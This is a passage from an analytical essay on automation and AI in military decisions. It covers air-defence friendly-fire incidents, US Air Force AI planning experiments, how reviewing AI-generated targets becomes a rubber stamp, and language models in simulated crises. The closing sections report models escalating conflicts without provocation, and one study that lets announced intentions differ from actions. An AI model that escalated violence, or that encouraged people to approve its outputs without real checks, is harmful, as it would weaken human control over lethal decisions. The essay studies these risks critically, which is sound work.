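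The crew were in the loop by the usual definition, since the battery fired only when they decided to. But nearly all their evidence came from the system they were supposed to check, so their approval was a poor safeguard and the classification was over-automated.

### Automatic operation among friendly aircraft

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (Arms Control Wonk, *Patriot Performance in Iraq*). The Defense Science Board (2005) reported that the system had classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was mistaken for an anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 must have been mistaken for a ballistic missile.

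Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the second shootdown in his book *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot crews kept their launchers on standby so that they could not fire. When a false ballistic-missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired without a further order. If this account is right, the order was a mode error, because making the launchers ready was only a preparation in one mode but allowed the system to fire in automatic mode.

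The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and reported that its operators learned to trust the software. The board thought heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but that it suited this war poorly. In 30 days, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

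Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is only about one in 20,000. But Patriots fired at nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 18% of these 11 targets were friendly. As with the warnings discussed earlier, the share is high because real threats were so rare. The Board also noted that about 60 batteries could each observe many flights, which created millions of opportunities for a mistake.

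The same report calls Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas, and none caused damage or deaths. The Board counted eight as destroyed and the ninth as probably destroyed. The automation that endangered friendly aircraft may therefore have saved lives on the ground, though the report does not show how many of the nine missiles a slower, more manual crew would have missed.

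The Board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. But the crew that shot down the Tornado could already choose not to fire, so more control alone would not have been enough. The Board's other criticisms are at least as important. IFF had performed badly in exercises for years without anyone fixing it, and a battery could be "very much alone", with weak links to other radars and to its own headquarters.

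John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot for the US Army, similarly argued that the Army had automated the control of Patriot without working out how this would affect its crews, and had then trained them with drills that did not prepare them to question the machine. This is close to Bainbridge's argument that an automated system demands more of its operators.

### How the Army and the Navy divided the work

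US Navy ships carry a similar system called Aegis. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the two systems' settings, which correspond closely.

| Patriot setting | Closest Aegis setting | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Manual identification | Detects and tracks objects | Decide whether each is friendly, unknown or hostile |
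| Automatic identification | Identification doctrine | Assigns an identity from position, speed, IFF and other data | Decide whether to engage |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM | Picks out threatening targets | Order each engagement |
| Automatic engagement | Auto-Special | Fires at threats that meet set parameters | Stop an engagement if necessary |

The Army and the Navy used these settings differently. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because ballistic missiles leave little time to decide. In the Navy, several qualified sailors helped identify a track, and they could do so by hand even when the system was on an automatic setting. Kahn and colleagues describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy towards people.

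However, the Navy's approach did not make its crews slow to fire. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and told crews to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply. But if time was short and no correct reply came, the people making the decision had to follow a rule as crude as any in Patriot's software and assume that the contact was an enemy.

The accidents don't show which approach is safer. Patriot batteries in 2003 were mainly defending against ballistic missiles in one of the busiest airspaces in recent military history, while Aegis ships faced different threats. Nobody has published how often either service used each setting, so their error rates can't be compared. The Navy's accidents are more useful for showing what can go wrong when people make most of the decisions.

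### Correct data on the *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, and flew towards the ship on its normal route to Dubai. About seven minutes after take-off, the *Vincennes* shot it down and killed all 290 people on board.

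The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them, but Aegis recorded an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian IFF code. Kahn and colleagues report that analysis of the incident found that Aegis had worked correctly. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military inquiry, reached the same conclusion from the ship's recordings.

The captain, who had the authority to fire, had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to shoot. The ship radioed warnings, but the airliner did not answer. According to Fogarty, the crew misread the situation largely because they were under stress and unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

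The crew had reasons to expect an attack. The ship was already under attack, and intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the *Stark*, the year before. Kahn and colleagues cite all three to explain the strain on the crew.

They also treat the case as an example of bias against automation, but that description fits only loosely. Sailors called out that the aircraft was descending, apparently because they had misread or misremembered its altitude. There is little sign that they saw the correct reading and disbelieved it. A clearer Aegis display might have helped someone who had misread the altitude, but more trust in the system would not have.

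The large screens in front of the captain showed where the aircraft was, but not whether it was climbing. Someone had to read a series of altitudes from a smaller display, work out the trend and announce it in a noisy room. Aegis could have calculated the trend and put the word "climbing" beside the aircraft's symbol. That would have automated a little more of the analysis without reducing the captain's authority.

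It is harder to say what would have happened if Aegis had controlled the firing, because that depends on the parameters someone had entered. A rule against firing at climbing aircraft with civilian codes would have saved the airliner, but an enemy pilot could exploit it by climbing and sending a civilian code before attacking. Having equipment check people, as Fitts and colleagues proposed, might be better. When the captain gave his order, Aegis could have displayed a warning that the target was climbing, which takes a second or two to read.

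### Defences that stayed off

The attack on the *Stark* is the opposite kind of accident. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. The crew had known about the aircraft for some time and had asked it by radio to identify itself, but Iraq was not an enemy of the United States and they did not expect an attack. A lookout saw a missile only seconds before it struck.

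The *Stark* carried Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun with its own radar that can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself. The crew had left it on standby. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the Navy's inquiry, blamed the captain and the officer in charge of the watch for failing to prepare the ship to defend itself.

Nobody could have operated the Phalanx gun, the last line of defence, by hand. An Exocet travels roughly 300 metres a second and Phalanx can hit targets out to about 1.5 kilometres, so there are about five seconds in which to shoot the missile down. A sailor can hardly understand a request for approval in that time, let alone check it. A gun like this is therefore useful only if someone authorises it to fire before the missile comes within range.

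An automatic setting would therefore have improved the *Stark*'s chances of escape but not guaranteed it. The gun was mounted near the stern, where the ship's own structure blocked part of its field of fire, and it would have had to stop two missiles.

Hezbollah hit the Israeli corvette *Hanit* with an anti-ship missile off Beirut on 14 July 2006, killing four sailors. The ship carried defences against such missiles, but they were not active. The Israeli navy had not treated anti-ship missiles as a likely threat off Lebanon, and many Israeli aircraft were flying nearby, which made automatic defences riskier to use.

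These two cases are the best evidence here of harm from too little automation. But people made the fatal decisions before the last five seconds, by choosing settings based on a mistaken estimate of the danger. A faster or more accurate gun would also have stayed on standby, so the crews needed either a better estimate or a machine that could warn them when its setting no longer suited the situation. For example, it could sound an alarm if it detected a missile's radar while the gun was on standby.

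Leaving the gun on automatic all the time is also dangerous. During the 1991 Gulf War, a Phalanx on the American frigate *Jarrett* fired at chaff, the metal strips ships release to confuse missiles. Some of its rounds hit the battleship *Missouri*, which had released the chaff. A captain who sails among friendly ships and aircraft for months has to weigh the risk of hitting them against the possibility of an attack.

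The attack on the *Stark* may have contributed to the loss of Flight 655, because the captain of the *Vincennes* knew what had happened to a ship that waited too long. Nobody can measure how much this influenced the decision to fire, but it illustrates how correcting one error can encourage the opposite one.

### The *Gettysburg* and the silent transponders

Thirty-six years after the *Vincennes* shootdown, the USS *Gettysburg*, also an American cruiser with Aegis, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea on the night of 21 December 2024. The *Gettysburg* was in charge of air and missile defence for the *Harry S. Truman* carrier group, which had just carried out its first strike on the Houthis in Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation in detail.

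Two F/A-18s were coming in to land on the carrier when the *Gettysburg* fired at them. The first missile destroyed one jet after both crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

The crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. They believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and their system displayed the two jets as "unknown" rather than "friendly". By Shukla's chronology, the first launch came about a minute after the tracks were detected, and the second some 40 seconds later.

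The *Gettysburg* had one of the most modern versions of Aegis in service, as TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* points out. But the equipment that should have identified the jets kept failing. Shukla reports an average of 11 IFF faults a day in the preceding week, and five failures in the last five hours that nobody reported to the carrier. The sailors on watch didn't know that IFF wasn't working. Link 16, the data network that shares aircraft positions, had also been down for about three hours that evening.

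A hypothetical calculation shows how much this ignorance could matter. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 objects approaching the carrier are friendly and 100 are hostile. Working IFF gets a reply from 98% of the friendly ones, so 18 friendly objects and all 100 hostile ones stay silent. The probability that a silent object is hostile is then 100 out of 118, or about 85%. If IFF has failed, all 1,000 are silent, and the probability is only 10%. Even if the crew think IFF has a 50% chance of working, the probability is about 18%.

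A missing friendly reply could therefore be a reason for alarm or mean almost nothing, depending on whether the IFF equipment is working. A crew can't tell which unless the display also shows the equipment's status. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a related problem, although the fault was in the aircraft.

Other evidence could still have saved the jet, which was flying at 300 knots and had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The Washington Times (2025) reports that investigators found "multiple data points" indicating friendly aircraft. But the crew of the *Gettysburg* had not taken part in planning the strike, and the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group.

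The captain ordered the engagement in self-defence. Investigators found the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that the captain had low situational awareness and that the team on watch failed to restore it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, too little challenge from the rest of the crew and poor cohesion across the group, and does not mention automation.

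Other accounts connect the accident with technology. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of information from the ship's systems. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem affected Aegis ships generally, and another said that the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The documented failure was in identification, and people decided to shoot.

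Under what the Navy calls command by negation, the *Gettysburg* could act unless a superior stopped it, much as an automated system can act unless a human on the loop stops it. According to Air Force Times, the officer on watch for the group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The missiles were 40 seconds apart, so even an order after one minute would have come too late to stop the second launch. The power to stop an action is of little use if stopping it takes longer than the action itself, whether a machine or another officer is acting.

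### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026, two days into the US-Israeli war on Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could suggest a missile battery such as Patriot.

The available reports point to a fighter pilot instead. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter, who said that fire from the ground was no longer the leading theory. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwait's airspace. The Aviationist's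 *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) describes footage that, if genuine, shows the F/A-18 attacking at least one F-15E from close enough for the pilot to recognise it by eye.

These reports rest on unnamed sources and an unverified video. They leave out what the pilot's instruments showed, what ground controllers had told the pilot and whether the F-15Es' transponders were on. No official inquiry had appeared by early December 2026. Within days of the shootdown, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) treated it as a warning about AI, but there is no public evidence that AI or an automatic firing mode played any part.

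The same caution applies to the F-16 that another American aircraft shot down over the Middle East on 4 December 2026, after Iran had launched drones and missiles at ships and US forces. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the pilot ejected and the investigation is still under way. So far, both incidents show only that armed forces still shoot down friendly aircraft when drones and missiles are in the same airspace.

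### Why the cases can't give an error rate

Military authorities publish inquiries mostly when something has gone badly wrong. If an automatic setting destroys a missile, the public may hear that a ship defended itself, but rarely which setting the crew used. The same is true when a sailor notices a wrong classification and prevents a launch. The nine missile engagements in the Defense Science Board's report are unusual because a published review counted successes as well as failures.

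Accident records leave out the attacks that automation stopped, which can considerably distort the comparison between too much and too little automation. Suppose crews use automatic fire in 1,000 attacks. It stops 50 missiles that people would have been too slow to stop, and it shoots down two friendly aircraft. The public record would contain two inquiries into over-automation and very little about the 50 ships or bases that survived. If the crews had kept the same defences on standby, the record would contain up to 50 inquiries like the one into the *Stark*.

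The accidents are much better evidence of how failures happen than of how often. They suggest that changing who fires does little good if the identification is wrong and nobody can check it. The crew that shot down the Tornado and the captain of the *Gettysburg* had the authority to hold fire, but they lacked a working IFF reply and good links to people who knew where the friendly aircraft were. Only the attacks on the *Stark* and the *Hanit* directly support more automatic firing, and only against threats that leave a few seconds to respond.

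Investigators would also need logs from nights without accidents to find out which automation setting is safer overall. Houthi forces had tried to attack US Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times in the roughly 14 months before the *Gettysburg* fired on its own side, according to a chart that Air Force Times describes. Records of those encounters could show how often Aegis misidentified a friendly aircraft, how often a sailor corrected it and how much time was left, but the Navy has not published such figures.

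## What is gained and lost when AI speeds up decisions?

The air-defence crews had minutes or less to decide because missiles and aircraft move fast. A staff planning a strike on a building can often take hours or days. AI can remove much of the planning work, but it can also produce options faster than anyone can examine them, which puts planners under the same time pressure as an air-defence crew. Tempo, the rate at which people must make decisions relative to the time each one needs, may then rise even if the enemy does nothing new.

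### The US Air Force's experiments

Most of the published figures on the gains come from DASH, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, a series of experiments the US Air Force began in Las Vegas in 2025. In each two-week sprint, teams of programmers write software for one small part of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and other forces during an operation. Military crews try the software in a simulated conflict, and the Air Force compares their results with those of people working without it.

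In the first sprint, the software worked out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable against a given unit or object. Four company teams and one Air Force team took part, according to MilitarySpot. American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that with the AI they decided seven times faster and found three times as many valid solutions, while the software made about as many errors as people did. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because the staff used the AI second.

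DASH 2, in July 2025, dealt with choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said that the software generated ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to generate three. Some of the software's options would not have worked. For example, it might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud.

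Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme behind the sprints, gave different figures in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, putting the gain at 16 times the speed and 30 times as many solutions. The earlier figures of eight seconds instead of 16 minutes and ten options instead of three work out to 120 times the speed and just over three times as many options. The two officers were probably measuring different things, so none of these numbers is safe to quote alone.

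DASH 3 followed in September 2025 with harder problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship or moving aircraft whose home base had been damaged. According to Henley's Air Force release, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the software drafted courses of action in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. Of the best tool's drafts, 97% were workable, compared with 48% of those written by people.

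| Experiment | Task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Find possible actions | 7 times faster | Errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | 8 seconds instead of 16 minutes | Errors on par with people's; one tool about 70% valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft a course of action | Under 1 minute instead of 19 | Best tool 97% workable, people 48% |
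| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | 5 or 6 tasks in the time of one | No figures yet |

The gain in speed is so large that even a good deal of measurement error would not erase it. The gain in quality is much less certain. The 97% figure is for the best of several tools, and the Air Force gave no figures for the others, so the comparison is between the best tool and ordinary human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) also reports that the winning company had cleaned the data beforehand, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written guidance into a form its software could use.

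The people were working outside their training. Most knew air operations but also had to plan for ships, satellites and electronic warfare, with about 20 pages of new material to remember and an hour to solve the problems. One had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The Air Force made the task unfamiliar deliberately, to stress them, and a real war may well present staffs with unfamiliar problems. But the 48% does not measure how an experienced staff performs at its usual job.

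Henley reports that the simulation also could not fully include weather, so organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield by hand. Cloud had caused the kind of mistake that Claude described two months earlier, so the 97% score comes from problems that left out part of a known difficulty.

DASH 3's published figures also compare software alone with people alone, whereas the Air Force intends people to work from the software's drafts. In the reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues, people with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone, so a crew given a tool whose plans are workable 97% of the time may not choose workable plans that often. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

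Drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model. If a plan takes two hours and this step takes 19 minutes of that, cutting the step to one minute shortens the whole process by 15%. To save much more time, the Air Force has to speed up the other steps too, and it has begun to try. In May 2026 it ran a larger experiment, MASH, in which tools from different companies worked in sequence to identify objects, match weapons or other capabilities to them and draft courses of action. One captain said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that a team could now do a task five or six times in the 50 minutes to an hour it had taken to do it once.

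When tools are linked, an error in one can carry into the next. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and they err independently, all three are right only 73% of the time, unless a person corrects a mistake along the way. When Ohlund described MASH, the Air Force was still analysing its data. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley says a later sprint used problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more like those in war, but evaluators will find it harder to agree on which answers are right. The release gives no figures for speed or errors.

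### Staffs that plan with a chatbot

The DASH tools did narrow jobs with prepared data. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe two exercises at the US Army War College in which officers used Donovan, a general language model built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

On 18 July 2025, a team played a game about the Army's command in the Pacific. Organisers had discouraged the team from using AI at the outset, but as soon as the rules allowed it, the players asked an AI system called Donovan for a solution. Its plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players built on it for half an hour before they realised that it could not work. Even then, one of them defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The delay nearly made the team lose the game.

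Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a first suggestion even after there is reason to move on. Anchoring can be hard to tell apart from the benefit that DASH participants reported. A lieutenant told Henley that some of the AI's drafts were "about 80% solutions" and made a good foundation. Starting from such a draft saves time if only details are missing, but wastes time if it leaves out something essential, such as fuel.

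The time AI saves depends heavily on the quality of its drafts. As a rough calculation, suppose a good draft saves 18 minutes, the difference in DASH 3, and a flawed one adds 30 minutes, as it did at the War College. If 97% of drafts are good, the staff saves about 17 minutes on average. At 70%, the figure for one DASH 2 tool, the average saving is less than four minutes, and below about 63% the staff would finish sooner without the software. This calculation counts only time and assumes that someone finds the flaw before the plan reaches the troops.

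In the other exercise, on 1 July, Army strategists in training wrote policy proposals in response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the scenario nor their papers mentioned Taiwan, and the model did not bring it up. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such systems cannot reason about situations without precedent, because they predict from patterns in past data. That conclusion goes far beyond what the exercise can support, because the students also missed Taiwan, and a single run of a model released in 2024 cannot show what their design prevents language models from doing. The exercise does show how a staff and its software could plausibly miss the same thing, since the software worked from the same papers as the students.

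Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and other exercises have had more favourable results. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that in a November 2025 wargame at the Army's Command and General Staff College, AI increased the volume of work and helped novice planners apply doctrine more deeply. The type of tool may explain part of the difference. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, found Donovan weak at computation and at reasoning about geography, which both matter when a plan must fit the available ships and fuel. The best DASH 3 tool had the quantities of ships and fuel in a form it could use.

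### The arithmetic of review

Whoever drafts the plans, someone has to check them. Whether a staff can keep up depends on its load:

load = arrivals per hour × hours per check ÷ number of reviewers.

While the load is above 1, work arrives faster than the reviewers can finish it, and the backlog grows.

Suppose a headquarters must review 1,000 targets in 24 hours and keeps 20 reviewers on duty at all times. That gives 480 working hours, or just under 29 minutes of one person's time per target. If a proper check takes two hours, the load is about 4.2 times their capacity. The reviewers would finish 240 targets in the 24 hours and need another 76 hours to clear the remaining 760. To keep up, the headquarters would need about 83 reviewers on duty at all times, or roughly 250 people working in three shifts.

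The number of targets in the example matches the first day of the war on Iran, but the staff did not have to start from nothing that day. U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* quotes General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as referring to "hundreds of preplanned targets", and IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* quotes him as saying that planning had taken months and in some cases years. The example therefore illustrates a constraint and does not reconstruct how the staff checked targets that day.

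Preparing target files earlier can relieve the constraint almost completely. If 800 of the 1,000 targets need only a ten-minute check that nothing has changed, and 200 new ones need two hours each, about 22 reviewers are enough. The quality of the overall review then depends on the ten-minute checks, because a building may have changed hands since an analyst compiled its file.

A load below 1 is also no guarantee of a prompt answer, because targets arrive unevenly. In a standard queueing model, with one reviewer, random arrivals and checks of varying length, the average time from arrival to decision is

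time per check ÷ (1 − load).

If checks take 30 minutes on average, a target spends an average of one hour waiting and being reviewed when reviewers are busy half the time, five hours when they are busy 90% of the time, and ten hours when they are busy 95% of the time. Reviewers therefore need some idle time to give fast answers, and a headquarters that staffs its review cell so that nobody is ever idle will regularly approve strikes on information that is half a day old.

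Faster software usually adds to the reviewer's workload because it produces more outputs to check without making each check faster. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. A person reading all of one tool's solutions in that hour would have about 0.6 seconds for each. The tools also ranked their solutions, so nobody would need to read them all, but the ranking would then largely determine which ones were chosen.

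### What people do when the queue grows

The best-known account of how people would behave under such a load is *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, a 2024 essay by Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College. The title refers to an episode of the American comedy *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and a friend have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps getting faster. They fall behind and start hiding chocolates in their mouths, hats and blouses. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

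Hill and Gerras expect officers in a fast war to do something similar. Officers who can't keep up may ask for help, but their colleagues will be just as busy, and giving up goes against military culture. That leaves improvisation, and the essay describes three kinds. Officers may bundle many small decisions into one approval, defer to whatever the software recommends, or change the software's settings without permission. The new settings might lower the priority of some decisions, show officers less information about each one, or let the software handle more cases alone.

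Applied to the 1,000 targets, each of these brings the load below 1:

- If staff put the targets into packages of ten and spend two hours on each package, the load falls from 4.2 to about 0.4, but each target gets 12 minutes.
- If reviewers spend 20 seconds on each target, one person can clear all 1,000 in less than six hours.
- If someone sets the software to approve any target above a confidence threshold, and 800 pass, the 20 reviewers can give the other 200 their full two hours.

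In all three cases, a commander who looked only at the backlog would think the problem was solved. In the first two, an officer would still formally be in the loop, and might well believe they were in the loop in practice too.

Hill and Gerras cite an Israeli officer who described spending 20 seconds on each target suggested by the Lavender system and having "zero added value as a human". Another officer said that the system had 36,000 more targets waiting. One person could approve that many in 200 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 72,000 hours if each check took two hours.

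Part of the argument is arithmetic and hard to dispute. If the load stays above 1, either targets go unreviewed or the reviews get shorter. Which of these happens depends on how people behave, and the essay bases its prediction on the theory of cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs), two officers' recollections and a television comedy. The Israeli soldiers in *Black Box Warfare* were reluctant to follow software, but they had no queue. An experiment that varied the queue and kept the targets the same would test the prediction directly.

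The essay also assumes that nobody can slow the rate at which targets come up for decision. That is true when an enemy fires missiles, but an attacker who strikes fixed buildings largely sets the pace. A headquarters that can review 240 targets a day can choose to strike only 240 a day. It may have military reasons to hit 1,000 at once, such as destroying air defences before their crews can react, but its own plan then causes the shortage of time, and the commander can weigh that shortage against the benefits.

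Hill and Gerras think human control in such systems will be an illusion, and they do not call for people to check more carefully. They think armed forces will probably end up letting AI make lethal decisions by itself, and that a machine designed to minimise harm to people might make more compassionate choices than a hurried officer with a decision aid. In the last part of their series, Hill and Gerras (2024) urge the United States to prepare for this shift, partly through arms control. Wilcox and Metcalf, who teach at the same college, also worry about officers approving what they don't understand, but they want to keep language models from running staff work by themselves.

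Witnesses told members of Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

### When a careful check loses the battle

In some tasks, operators who respond to an excessive load by taking more time are certain to fail. Nobody would have had time to approve a shot from the gun on the *Stark*, for example. Slower weapons create the same problem when they arrive in large numbers. Suppose 90 drones approach a base over ten minutes, three operators each need 30 seconds to confirm one, and no gun may fire at a drone without confirmation. The operators can confirm only 60, so the guns cannot fire at the other 30.

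Computer networks can fail even faster. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that infections by Slammer, a program that spread itself across the internet, initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. It infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. At the initial rate, infections would double 14 times while an administrator took two minutes to approve a countermeasure, turning one infected machine into more than 16,000.

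Hill and Gerras add that delays can spread. If a drone swarm, a jamming aircraft and a missile battery have to act together, a late approval for one disrupts the timing of the others, and the next recommendation is based on a situation that no longer exists.

Whether to insist on a check depends on what it prevents and what it costs. Ignoring sound recommendations that a reviewer wrongly rejects, a check is worth its delay if

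share wrong × share of errors caught × harm of a wrong action > share right × chance that the delay comes too late × value of a right action.

Suppose software is wrong 5% of the time, and a wrong action does ten times as much harm as a right one does good. For the suspected rocket warehouse, a reviewer with two hours might catch 60% of the errors, with a 2% chance that the rockets leave in the meantime. If the benefit of a successful strike is 1, the review prevents 0.30 of harm and loses 0.019 of benefit, so it is easily worthwhile. For a missile heading towards a ship, a reviewer with a few seconds might catch 20% of the errors and make the shot too late 90% of the time. The review then prevents 0.10 of harm and loses about 0.86 of benefit. It would be worthwhile only if a wrong shot did more than 85 times as much harm as a right one does good.

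These numbers are invented, but the gap between the two cases is large enough that it would remain even with quite different guesses. Cyber defence is easier still in one respect, because many of its actions are reversible. If software wrongly disconnects a healthy computer, an administrator can reconnect it an hour later, so the mistake does little harm unless the computer runs a hospital or a radar.

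The calculation also shows why "speed wins" is a weak general argument for automation. Supporters of faster targeting often cite missile defence, where delay nearly always means failure. An hour's delay is usually much less likely to spoil a strike on a warehouse, a bridge or a headquarters, and the chance has to be estimated for each kind of target. A mobile launcher falls in between, since it may drive off within minutes of firing.

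### More lawful targets, less restraint

Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky, two specialists in the law of war, argue that speed can do harm even if every strike is lawful and every target correct. Shereshevsky explains that the law of war forbids some attacks, such as intentional attacks on civilians, and permits others, but does not require an army to carry out every attack it permits. Armies have usually attacked much less than the law allows, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they could not find or process more targets. Software that generates lawful targets in bulk removes this limit on finding and processing them, so armies move closer to the maximum that the law allows.

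The time needed for review has limited how many strikes can be approved, though nobody designed it to. Twenty reviewers who need two hours for each target can't approve more than 240 a day. If software cuts the check to 20 minutes without losing accuracy, the same people can approve 1,440. Suppose each strike is expected to kill one civilian, and a lawyer correctly judges each time that this is not excessive for the military advantage. The expected number of civilian deaths can still rise from 240 to 1,440 a day. Under the proportionality rule, lawyers weigh the harm and advantage of each attack, so they can apply it correctly 1,440 times without anyone having to ask whether the total is acceptable.

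Shereshevsky presents this as theory, not as a finding, and two objections seem important. The first is that aircraft and bombs may run out before targets do. If a force can carry out only 200 strikes a day, a longer target list changes which targets it hits but not how many, and a commander could use the wider choice to avoid the strikes most dangerous to civilians. The second, which Shereshevsky raises, is that in a deeply hostile war fought in cities, an army without such software might destroy just as much by attacking as widely as human capacity allowed.

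Both objections can be tested in principle. If the restraint argument is right, strikes will increase when the supply of targets does, and the average military value of a target will fall as the force works down the list. Records of strikes before and after an army adopted a system could show whether this happened, if they also included how many bombs and aircraft were available.

Shany and Shereshevsky consider, as one remedy, a stricter proportionality rule for strikes assisted by such software. The law could presume a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allow strikes only on high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that "high value" is hard to define and that a defender could exploit the rule by placing more of its forces among civilians. A threshold for each strike also wouldn't limit the total harm across strikes, so it would address the argument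 only indirectly.

### Language models in simulated crises

Speed also affects what the other side does. If both governments in a crisis use AI to interpret events and draft responses, each has less time to notice that it has misunderstood the other. Researchers cannot experiment on real crises, so several groups have had language models act out simulated ones.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peaceful negotiation to nuclear attack, and another language model described the consequences. The team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident.

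All five models escalated, even without provocation, and the countries often drifted into arms races. Nuclear attacks were rare. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. A headquarters would be unlikely to use that version, but its results suggest that training greatly affects how a model behaves in a crisis.

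Rivera and colleagues had no human players to compare with the models, but Lamparth, Corso and colleagues did in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They gave teams drawn from 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams' decisions. The human and simulated decisions were broadly similar but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive.

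The simulated teams were also poor imitations of people. Their discussions were implausibly harmonious, and instructions describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The results did depend on which model was used and whether it simulated a debate before deciding. A general might therefore get different advice by changing a setting that seems unrelated to strategy.

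Both studies used models that are now outdated. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, used the newer GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each of 21 games, two models led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

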